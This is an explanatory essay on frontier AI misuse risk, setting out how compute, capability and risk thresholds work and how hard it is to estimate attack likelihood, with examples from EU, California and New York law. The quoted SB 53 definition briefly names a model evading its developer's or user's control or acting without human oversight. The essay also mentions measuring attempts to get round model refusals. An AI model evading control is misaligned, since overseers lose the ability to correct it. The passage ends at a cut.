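# Estimating the likelihood of catastrophic AI misuse, and why limits on risk are harder to apply than limits on capability

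## Limits on compute, capability and risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that what helps a vaccine researcher or a network administrator may also help someone who wants to kill people or cut off a city's power. Developers and governments have responded by setting thresholds, which are points fixed in advance at which a developer must take extra safety measures. A threshold can be based on how much computation went into a model, what the model can do, or how much harm is likely to follow from it. Society cares about the harm, but a limit on harm is the hardest to apply because somebody has to estimate the probability of a deliberate act that is rare and, in its worst forms, has never happened.

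Here, "risk" means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, as defined in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. The near-certain theft of some passwords and a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic are both risks, and ranking them requires considering severity as well as probability.

### One imagined model, three thresholds

Suppose a developer has just trained a model, using 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and wants to release it.

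A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, and the AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above that figure has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. To apply the threshold, the developer needs one number from its own records, which it could have forecast before training began, and for the imagined model that number is above 10²⁵.

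That verdict is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that a compute limit can miss small models with harmful abilities and burden evaluators with many large, harmless ones. The EU rule allows for such errors. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls training compute one of several approximations of capability, and a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Compute works as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

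A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safety measures become necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces one from the developer Anthropic's policy at the time: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can't tell from training records whether the imagined model has that ability, so it has to test the model. It could ask biologists to write questions and grade the answers, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. Someone then has to judge whether the help was significant. If it was, the developer has to respond, which might mean stronger safeguards, tighter security or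 a pause.

A risk threshold states directly how much harm is too much, as a likelihood and a severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the general pattern: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. For the imagined model, let the limit be half a percentage point added to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The developer now needs to know how many groups attempt such an attack in a year (*N*), what share of them would use this model (*u*), and each group's chance of success without the model (*p*₀) and with it (*p*₁). When the probabilities are small, the increase is roughly

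$$\Delta P \approx N \times u \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

In an invented example, ten groups try each year, half of them would use the model, and its help raises a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The total increase in risk is 10 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.01, or one percentage point, which is twice the limit. If only two groups try and the other figures stay the same, the increase is 0.2 percentage points, which is below the limit, so the developer may go ahead.

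The capability tests were identical in both cases. They help estimate the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀, but only roughly, because a trial with volunteers is very different from an attack. They don't show whether two groups will try or ten. Koessler and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that risk also depends on the number of malicious actors, their resources and willingness to use the model, and how well prepared society is.

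### Baseline, uplift, marginal risk and residual risk

The invented figures also help with four terms that recur throughout the literature.

*Baseline risk* is the risk without the AI system in question. If ten groups each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the baseline is about 1% a year.

*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's success, speed or reach from using the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes it as assistance that takes people beyond what they could do with the other resources available to them. Here the uplift is threefold, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

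*Marginal risk* is the absolute increase in risk that the system causes over the baseline. With five of the ten groups using the model, the yearly probability rises from 1% to 2%, so the marginal risk is one percentage point. A model can provide a lot of uplift but add very little marginal risk if it triples the chances of success for people who almost never try.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose refusals and account monitoring keep four of the five groups from getting any help. The yearly probability then falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the model's contribution falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2. A release that would have exceeded the limit now meets it, provided the safeguards actually stop four of the five groups.

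A system's marginal risk depends on what "without the system" means. Among the policies that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI's measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's used a baseline without generative AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies that let the company judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practices. They object that such clauses tie the standard to whatever the industry is doing. For example, if ten developers in turn each add a tenth of a point to the existing risk, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the total has risen by a full point.

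### What it takes to operationalise a threshold

Operationalising a threshold means specifying it so that competent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. The EU's compute threshold comes close to this. Two auditors with the same training records might disagree about what to include in the count, but they will rarely disagree about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

Capability thresholds are more mixed. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria and found that most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. If 20% of novices in a trial finished a task unaided and 30% finished it with the model, two honest biologists could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A policy would leave less room for disagreement if it named the task, the participants,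 the comparison group and the size of difference that counts. The policies are also imprecise about safeguards. The study's example of a measurable standard is that attempts to get round a model's refusals must succeed less than 1% of the time, and no company had published a standard like this.

A risk threshold needs more than precise wording. Two competent assessors can apply a limit of "half a percentage point a year" to the same test results and, on the figures above, reach opposite verdicts if one believes that two groups a year will try and the other that ten will. Assessors therefore also need a shared method for turning evidence into a probability, and evidence good enough to keep their answers close together.

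Experts on AI policy seem to want thresholds that outsiders can check. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They were much less sure that a threshold has to be a number, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing, the largest neutral share for any statement. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

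### Risk thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no manufacturer could confirm the figure by flying one aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how such a figure can be derived from an objective of fewer than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Assuming a large aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

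Manufacturers then have to show by analysis that a design meets the figure. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, has one section on calculating average probability per flight-hour and another on justifying the assumptions and data sources used. According to the Frontier Model Forum, aviation's limits work because regulators have empirical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail.

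According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK's nuclear rules treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

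The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also ties severity to likelihood fault by fault. For the faults that a plant's design must withstand, one of ONR's targets sets these levels for the radiation dose to a person outside the site (the millisievert, mSv, is a unit of dose):

| Expected frequency of the fault | Dose level, off-site |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv |
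| Between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years | 10 mSv |
| Less than once in 10,000 years | 100 mSv |

The rarer the fault, the larger the dose that the target tolerates. That is the legal definition of risk turned into a working rule.

*The new safety assessment principles*, a guide by the consultancy Risktec to an earlier edition of the UK rules, explains that most of these numbers are targets, and that an operator may exceed even the upper levels if it can make an extremely robust case that further reduction is impracticable. Showing that a reactor meets the targets also takes a good deal of analysis. For the UK EPR, a reactor design, EDF Energy had to work through the different ways radioactivity could escape, including some without damage to the core, and total the risk to a person off-site before it could compare that risk with the targets.

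At the AI Action Summit in France, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD asked people from the nuclear and aviation industries and from AI companies how much of this applies to AI. An OECD.AI post on the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists the main objections: frontier systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to list. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

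That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for complete data before starting, but it doesn't supply the missing inputs. Engineers can count how often pumps fail across many plants, and a pump's failure rate stays much the same after they publish it. People planning an attack, however, read about safeguards and change their plans.

### The Seoul commitments

The main international promise on thresholds let companies choose their metric. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to develop or deploy a model only if they judged that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text reproduced in the policy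 archive AGORA, allows a threshold to be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, but says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Most companies chose to set limits on capability. By December 2025 twelve had published policies, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Stelling and colleagues found no policy that stated a tolerable level of risk as a probability together with a severity. xAI, OpenAI and Magic described severity at least partly in numbers, but none of them said how probable such an event would have to be before the company held a model back. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds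 of attack. OpenAI set its bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, too, developers should define tiers of risk by capability and may add risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues had similarly recommended that, for the time being, developers base most decisions on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds. A developer that takes this advice still has to write a risk threshold before it can set the capability thresholds.

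## Stating a risk threshold precisely enough to apply

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to define a risk threshold. They looked at limits in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, rocket launches and shipping, and identified the choices involved in defining one: the type of harm, the scenarios, the period, the territory, the kind of causation, the baseline and the acceptable level. Any one of these choices can change whether a model is judged to exceed the threshold.

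The limit in the imagined case allowed a model to add at most half a percentage point to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose the developer's safeguards now stop three of the five groups that would have used the model. The model raises the chance of success for each of the other two from 0.1% to 0.3%, so it adds 0.4 percentage points and stays within the limit. All the figures for this model, here and below, are invented. The model and its safeguards stay the same in what follows, and only the wording of the limit changes.

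### Harm and scenarios

Deaths are a natural place to start because they are relatively easy to count, but a limit on deaths leaves out an attack that makes 1,000 people seriously ill and kills 50. If the model adds another 0.2 points to the probability of attacks like that, it stays within a limit on "more than 1,000 killed" but exceeds one on "more than 1,000 killed or seriously injured", because including those attacks brings the total to 0.6.

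A regulator could instead limit the probability of an earlier event, such as a group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues expect that probability to be easier to estimate, but they think the acceptable level is even harder to choose. The regulator would also have to judge how often a weapon leads to deaths.

A threshold must specify whether it applies to each scenario separately or to all of them together. Suppose the model also adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability that a cyberattack on hospitals or the power grid kills more than 1,000 people. The model passes if each kind of attack has its own limit of half a point, but fails if a single half-point limit covers both, because the total is 0.6. Two separate limits of half a point allow a full point in total, so a regulator who wants to hold the total at half a point has to make each limit stricter, for instance a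 quarter of a point each.

US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all the hazards combined. The three old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall allowance hardly changed. If they had kept the figure of 30 for the combined risk, the rule would have become three times as strict, even though no one had decided that launches should be safer.

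The merger could still change whether a particular launch met the rules. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old debris limit, but its total of 70 in a million passes the new combined limit. A combined limit lets an operator reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce, but it also allows one hazard to account for most of the risk.

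### Period and territory

A shorter period also needs a stricter limit, because less can go wrong in a month than in a year. Half a point a year is about 0.04 points a month. If a developer kept the figure of half a point but applied it to each month separately, the probability it could add over a year would be

$$1-(1-0.005)^{12} \approx 0.058$$

or almost six percentage points. For the same reason, nobody can compare limits from different industries without first converting them. Aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour comes to about three in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, and the nuclear industry already counts by the reactor-year.

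These conversions assume that the risk is spread evenly over time, which is doubtful for weapons projects. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle of AI companies, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, which would put it outside that period. Suppose the imagined model adds 0.4 points in its first year and 0.6 in each of the next four, as slower projects finish. It stays under the one-year limit of 0.5 points, but its five-year total of 2.8 exceeds the proportional limit of 2.5. The longer period captures more of the harm, but it also requires forecasting attackers and defences five years ahead.

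The territory a risk threshold covers is easier to define for a nuclear plant than for an AI model. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but a model available worldwide has no such boundary. If the 0.4 points refer to attacks in the developer's own country and the model adds another 0.2 points elsewhere, it stays within the limit when only national risk counts but exceeds it when worldwide risk does. A national regulator has reason to count only harm at home, but if every country did so, a model could be acceptable in each of them and still add several points to the risk worldwide. Koessler and colleagues think the territory may have to be unrestricted.

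### What counts as causing the harm

Under the standard legal test for causation, the model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The figure of 0.4 points follows that test. It includes only the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% for each of the two groups and leaves out attacks that would have succeeded anyway. A limit on attacks to which the model *contributed* would cover every success by a group that it helped, or 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points, and the model would exceed it.

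The but-for test can also count too many harms, since a widely used technology plays a small part in many events. Koessler and colleagues suggest restricting a limit to direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They admit that the line can be blurry. For example, if a group uses a model to commit fraud and spends the proceeds on a weapon, it is unclear whether harm from the weapon is a direct effect.

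The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was the first version of the state's law on frontier AI and has since been replaced. It attributed harm by another person to the developer only if three conditions held. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be something that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. If a model helps only two groups in the world, its developer could argue that an attack was possible but not probable.

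### The baseline and a sequence of releases

Each group's 0.1% chance of success was its chance "without the model", which might mean without this model but with the chatbots already on the market. If the chance with no AI at all would have been 0.02%, the model adds 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 percentage points relative to that baseline and fails. A developer could also compare its model with what it expects competitors to release soon. If a competitor's next model would raise each group's chance to 0.25% anyway, the developer's model adds only 0.1 points and passes easily.

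*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to tell "minimal" from "substantial" increases by comparing them with "appropriate base cases". In the imagined example, the answer depends on which base case is considered appropriate.

The choice matters even more over several releases. For example, the yearly probability of an attack might be 1% in a world without AI models, and four successively more capable models might each raise it by a further 0.4 percentage points.

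| Release | Yearly probability afterwards | Increase over existing models | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |

All four releases meet the limit of half a percentage point when each is measured against existing models, even though the yearly probability has more than doubled by the fourth. Only the first release meets the limit when the comparison is with no AI. The result is the same whether four companies release one model each or one company releases four, as long as each company may count its own earlier models in the baseline.

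Counting models that competitors are expected to release makes the problem worse. If two companies each assume that the other is about to release an equally capable model, each can conclude that its own release adds no risk, and both release their models. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed no-AI baseline prevents this, but it can also fail models that add no risk. Suppose a fifth company releases a model no better than the fourth company's, which is still available. Attackers gain nothing from the new model, so keeping it off the market would protect nobody. Measured against the baseline, though, it adds 1.6 points and fails.

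OpenAI has used both kinds of baseline. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the fixed 2021 baseline, but Fortune (2025) reported that under the same policy the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI can use the fixed baseline to help decide whether a model is dangerous, then use the moving one to help justify releasing it.

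One remedy would be to keep the limit on each release and also cap the total increase since a fixed date. A cap of one point would stop the third release in the table. Somebody would then have to decide which company may use the remaining 0.2 points, and no company can make that decision for the others.

Whatever the baseline, a threshold has to state the increase in risk in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

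### How much risk is acceptable

For the death of a single person, many regulators have settled on the same limit of one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre, in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The two ends of that range are a factor of 100,000 apart:

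| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable, per year | Acceptable, per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

These limits apply to different activities, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more cautious the Swiss are. But because the limits differ, nobody can follow the instruction "do what other industries do" until it specifies which limit to use.

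The imagined limit of half a percentage point, or one in 200, is far laxer than any figure in the table, and 50 times the level that the UK body called unacceptable. The model meets this limit but would fail under any of the others. Yet if a regulator copied the Swiss figure, no developer could show that it had met the limit, because guesses about how many groups will attempt an attack are far too imprecise.

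Regulators still usually set a risk threshold by copying an existing one. Some instead look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or at the risks of a competing technology, as US nuclear regulators did with coal. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary for AI because other industries may not offer comparable benefits, and they describe three trade-offs.

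The first is between harm and benefit. Regulators in shipping worked out how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

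There is also a question about what to put on the other side of the scale. The imagined model adds 0.4 points to the probability of at least 1,000 deaths, which is at least four expected deaths a year. Against the benefits of a product with hundreds of millions of users, four deaths might look like a small price. Some regulators deliberately give large accidents more weight than that calculation does. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is

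$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2} \text{ per year}$$

The acceptable probability is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths (*N* = 1), one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. It falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold.

A regulator can account for the cost of reducing the risk in two ways. It can set a laxer limit where safeguards are expensive, or it can keep the limit fixed and use cost only to determine how far below it a developer must go. The second approach is the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule from the nuclear industry.

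The last trade-off is between two errors, approving a dangerous model and blocking a useful one. Suppose the assessors estimate 0.4 points but think they could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so that the true figure might be 0.2 or 0.8. A regulator more worried about the first error could leave a margin by requiring an estimate below 0.25, and the model would fail. A regulator more worried about the second would accept the estimate of 0.4. Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for severe and irreversible harm, and Raman and colleagues also want developers to err on the side of safety. Whoever sets the limit should also specify whether it applies to the median or the mean of an uncertain estimate, since the two can differ widely.

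Companies have a stake in all of these trade-offs, and most of the people at risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should ideally set the risk threshold.

With every choice specified, the imagined limit might read: "In the 12 months after its release, the model may add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the probability that a biological attack anywhere in the world kills more than 1,000 people, compared with a world without generative AI, counting only attacks that would have failed in that world." This wording is clumsy, but assessors who disagreed about whether a model met the limit would be disagreeing about the facts, not about what the limit means.

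### What the laws and OpenAI's policies specify

California and New York have both written a definition of catastrophic harm from frontier AI into law. California's came first, with Senate Bill 53, or SB 53. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

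- provided expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), is almost word for word the same as California's. The act's first version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm" to 100 or more people. An amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California had itself lowered its threshold from more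 than 100 people, the number in a draft of SB 53 included in a California State Assembly analysis.

OpenAI set its bar for severe harm much higher, as the comparison shows:

| | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | First version of the RAISE Act | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or badly injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | Thousands |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
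| Wording on likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" risk | "Unreasonable" risk | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
| Numerical probability | None | None | None |

An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under both laws but not under OpenAI's definition, although OpenAI says its safety measures also address lesser harms.

The laws settle several of the choices above. The words "single incident" exclude a hundred separate ransomware attacks that cost $20 million each. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude a criminal who directs a model step by step. The laws do cover a terrorist who gets expert help from a model with a weapon. Both laws also set part of a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook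 but not to a competitor's chatbot.

The definitions give no period or territory and, most importantly, no probability. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a risk of one in 1,000 a year is "material", and a better estimate of the risk would not settle the matter. Both states leave developers to fill this gap with limits on capability. SB 53 and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, require large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law would cover the imagined model, because both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and this one used 4 × 10²⁵.

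The legal bar for severity is nevertheless spreading. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted it in October 2026 to define a major AI-enabled terrorist event, as one of them explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. OpenAI now works with two bars. OpenAI (2026) describes its older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and has published a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the new laws, including the EU's code of practice. The risks this second framework covers include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It states that OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and won't deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Its sections on accepting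 risk give no number for those levels.

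## Estimating how many people will try

OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm, and any such estimate depends on how many people will try to cause it. With the same test results, the first invented model exceeded its limit if ten groups a year attempted an attack but stayed within it if only two did. A capability test gives a volunteer or an evaluator a task to do with the model, so it can't measure how many other people want to do that task or what share of them would choose this model. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the misuse it has found, that evaluations are evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use that capability to develop a biological weapon.

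The number of attempts may also depend on the model. The version whose safeguards let two groups through adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. If its release leads one more group to try with its help, that group adds its whole 0.3% chance of success, because it would not have tried without the model. The total increase is then 0.7 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5.

An estimate of how many groups will attempt an attack depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose 100 groups a year start looking into a biological attack, ten of them get as far as practical work, and there is a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance of success is then 0.01% on average for each of the 100 groups, or 0.1% for each of the ten. Either figure gives the right total when multiplied by the matching count, but an assessor who multiplies one expert's count of 100 by another expert's 0.1% will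 get 10%, which is ten times too high.

### Fifty years without a catastrophe

An estimate can start from past attacks. In the past 50 years no terrorist group has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it used a chemical weapon.

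A record with no events in it still limits what the probability can be. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *q*, and it is the same every year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The record is compatible with a probability of almost 6% a year. Dividing three by the number of years is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

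The 6% is an upper bound, not a best guess. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would be 61% if *q* were 1% and 95% if *q* were 0.1%, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between them. It would take about 600 years without a catastrophe to lower the bound to half a percentage point, the most the imagined limit allows a model to add.

An assessor who wants a single figure has to assume something about *q* before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every value of *q* is equally likely, and gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5/51, or about 1%. The gap between the two is wider than the imagined limit, and it comes entirely from the choice of assumption.

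The calculation also assumes that *q* stayed the same for 50 years, although biotechnology changed enormously and chatbots that can help with laboratory work are only a few years old. If only the last three years resemble the future, the bound is 63%. The calculation also covers only successful attempts, not failed ones, many of which nobody will have discovered.

JASON, a panel that advises the Pentagon, faced the same difficulty with attacks on the scale of 9/11. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that the panel wanted to discourage attempts to predict them because nobody can validate a model of events that have not occurred. The panel saw greater promise in modelling more common events, if one assumes that the rare ones are correlated with them.

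### Which cases are similar enough?

A reference class is a set of past cases that an estimator considers similar enough to a new case to base a rate on. Several are defensible for biological attacks with AI. Past biological attacks are the closest match, but there are very few. Trained biologists have had relevant skills for decades, and the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year. Mass shooters clearly intend to kill but usually have no special expertise.

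The table estimates how many attempts people in each class would make in one country. The inputs are rounded or invented. There are 250,000 working biologists (10,000 enter the field each year and work for 25 years). There has been one lethal biological attack in 25 years, and for the biologist row, we assume a biologist carried it out. The model gives another 5 million people a biologist's practical skill. There are 20 mass shooters a year, and half of them would switch to a pathogen. Each attempt has a 0.3% chance of killing more than 1,000 people.

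| Reference class | Calculation | Attempts a year | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past biological attacks | 1 ÷ 25 | 0.04 | 0.012% |
| Trained biologists | 5 million ÷ (250,000 × 25) | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| Mass shooters | 20 × 0.5 | 10 | 3% |

The highest estimate of how many people will try is 250 times the lowest. With estimates based on past attacks or on biologists, the model would meet the half-point limit even if every attempt were attributed to it. With an estimate based on mass shooters, it would exceed the limit by a factor of six.

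Some people find it reassuring that attacks are rare even though many biologists have the skill to carry one out. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have deep biological expertise, according to the same article. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees this as a reason for concern, because a tool that gives malicious people the skill they lack removes the main protection against attacks.

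Amodei's point weakens the biologists as a reference class. They trained for years and have careers to lose, so their restraint is a poor guide to what people without either would do. But the estimate from mass shooters depends on the share who would switch weapons, and nobody has data on that. If the share is one in 100 instead of one in two, the estimate falls from ten attempts a year to 0.2. One reason to count capable and willing individuals separately, as Luca Righetti does in his model of bioterrorism, is that it at least makes this guess visible, while reporting only one reference class hides most of the uncertainty.

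Governments can also try to count dangerous people directly. A few weeks after 9/11, the director of the FBI told President George W. Bush that there were 331 "potential al-Qaeda operatives" in the United States. *Counting Ghosts*, a critical account of US counterterrorism, faults Bush for repeating this remarkably precise number without question in his memoirs almost a decade later. The word "potential" could cover anyone from a trained bomber to the subject of a mistaken tip. Estimating attempts from a count of suspects also requires estimating how many suspects are real operatives and how many of those will act.

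### The dispute over terrorism risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability at each fork. The tree began with an estimate of how often terrorist groups would start an attack. Some later forks represented chance physical events and others represented the terrorists' own decisions, but the assessment modeled both as random.

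In 2008 a National Academies committee rejected this approach in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The committee argued that terrorists watch defences and choose attacks that are likely to achieve what they want, whereas in the tree their choices did not depend on the consequences. It proposed models in which the attacker picks the option with the highest expected damage, and it advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the faults were corrected. DHS replied that advice about the scope of its assessments was "far afield" from the committee's job of reviewing methods.

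The committee also told DHS to remove the first stage, the frequency of attack. That makes sense for choosing between defences, where it is useful to ask what an attacker would do if there were one. But without an attack frequency, a developer can't calculate the yearly probability it needs to tell whether its model meets a risk threshold.

Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes their central claim that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor currently knows. On this view, a probability assigned to a terrorist's decision expresses the analyst's uncertainty, just as a machine's failure probability does, and doesn't imply that the terrorist chooses at random. Ezell and his co-authors measured risk as the probability of an attack, times the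 probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. The estimate for the imagined model has much the same form.

Brown and Cox answered that attackers, unlike machines, can read a risk assessment and change their plans. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too likely to fail. The third attack is then the most likely, so the ranking is wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rank first, their top choice will be correct even if they ranked the attacks at random.

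Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect fully against one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds chooses B, so the defender should protect against B.

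Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker turns to A. The expected number of lives saved is then

$$\text{protect B only: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{protect both: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

The defender's information is the same as before, but the best defence has changed because of something that only the attacker will learn.

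Historical success rates can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invented this record:

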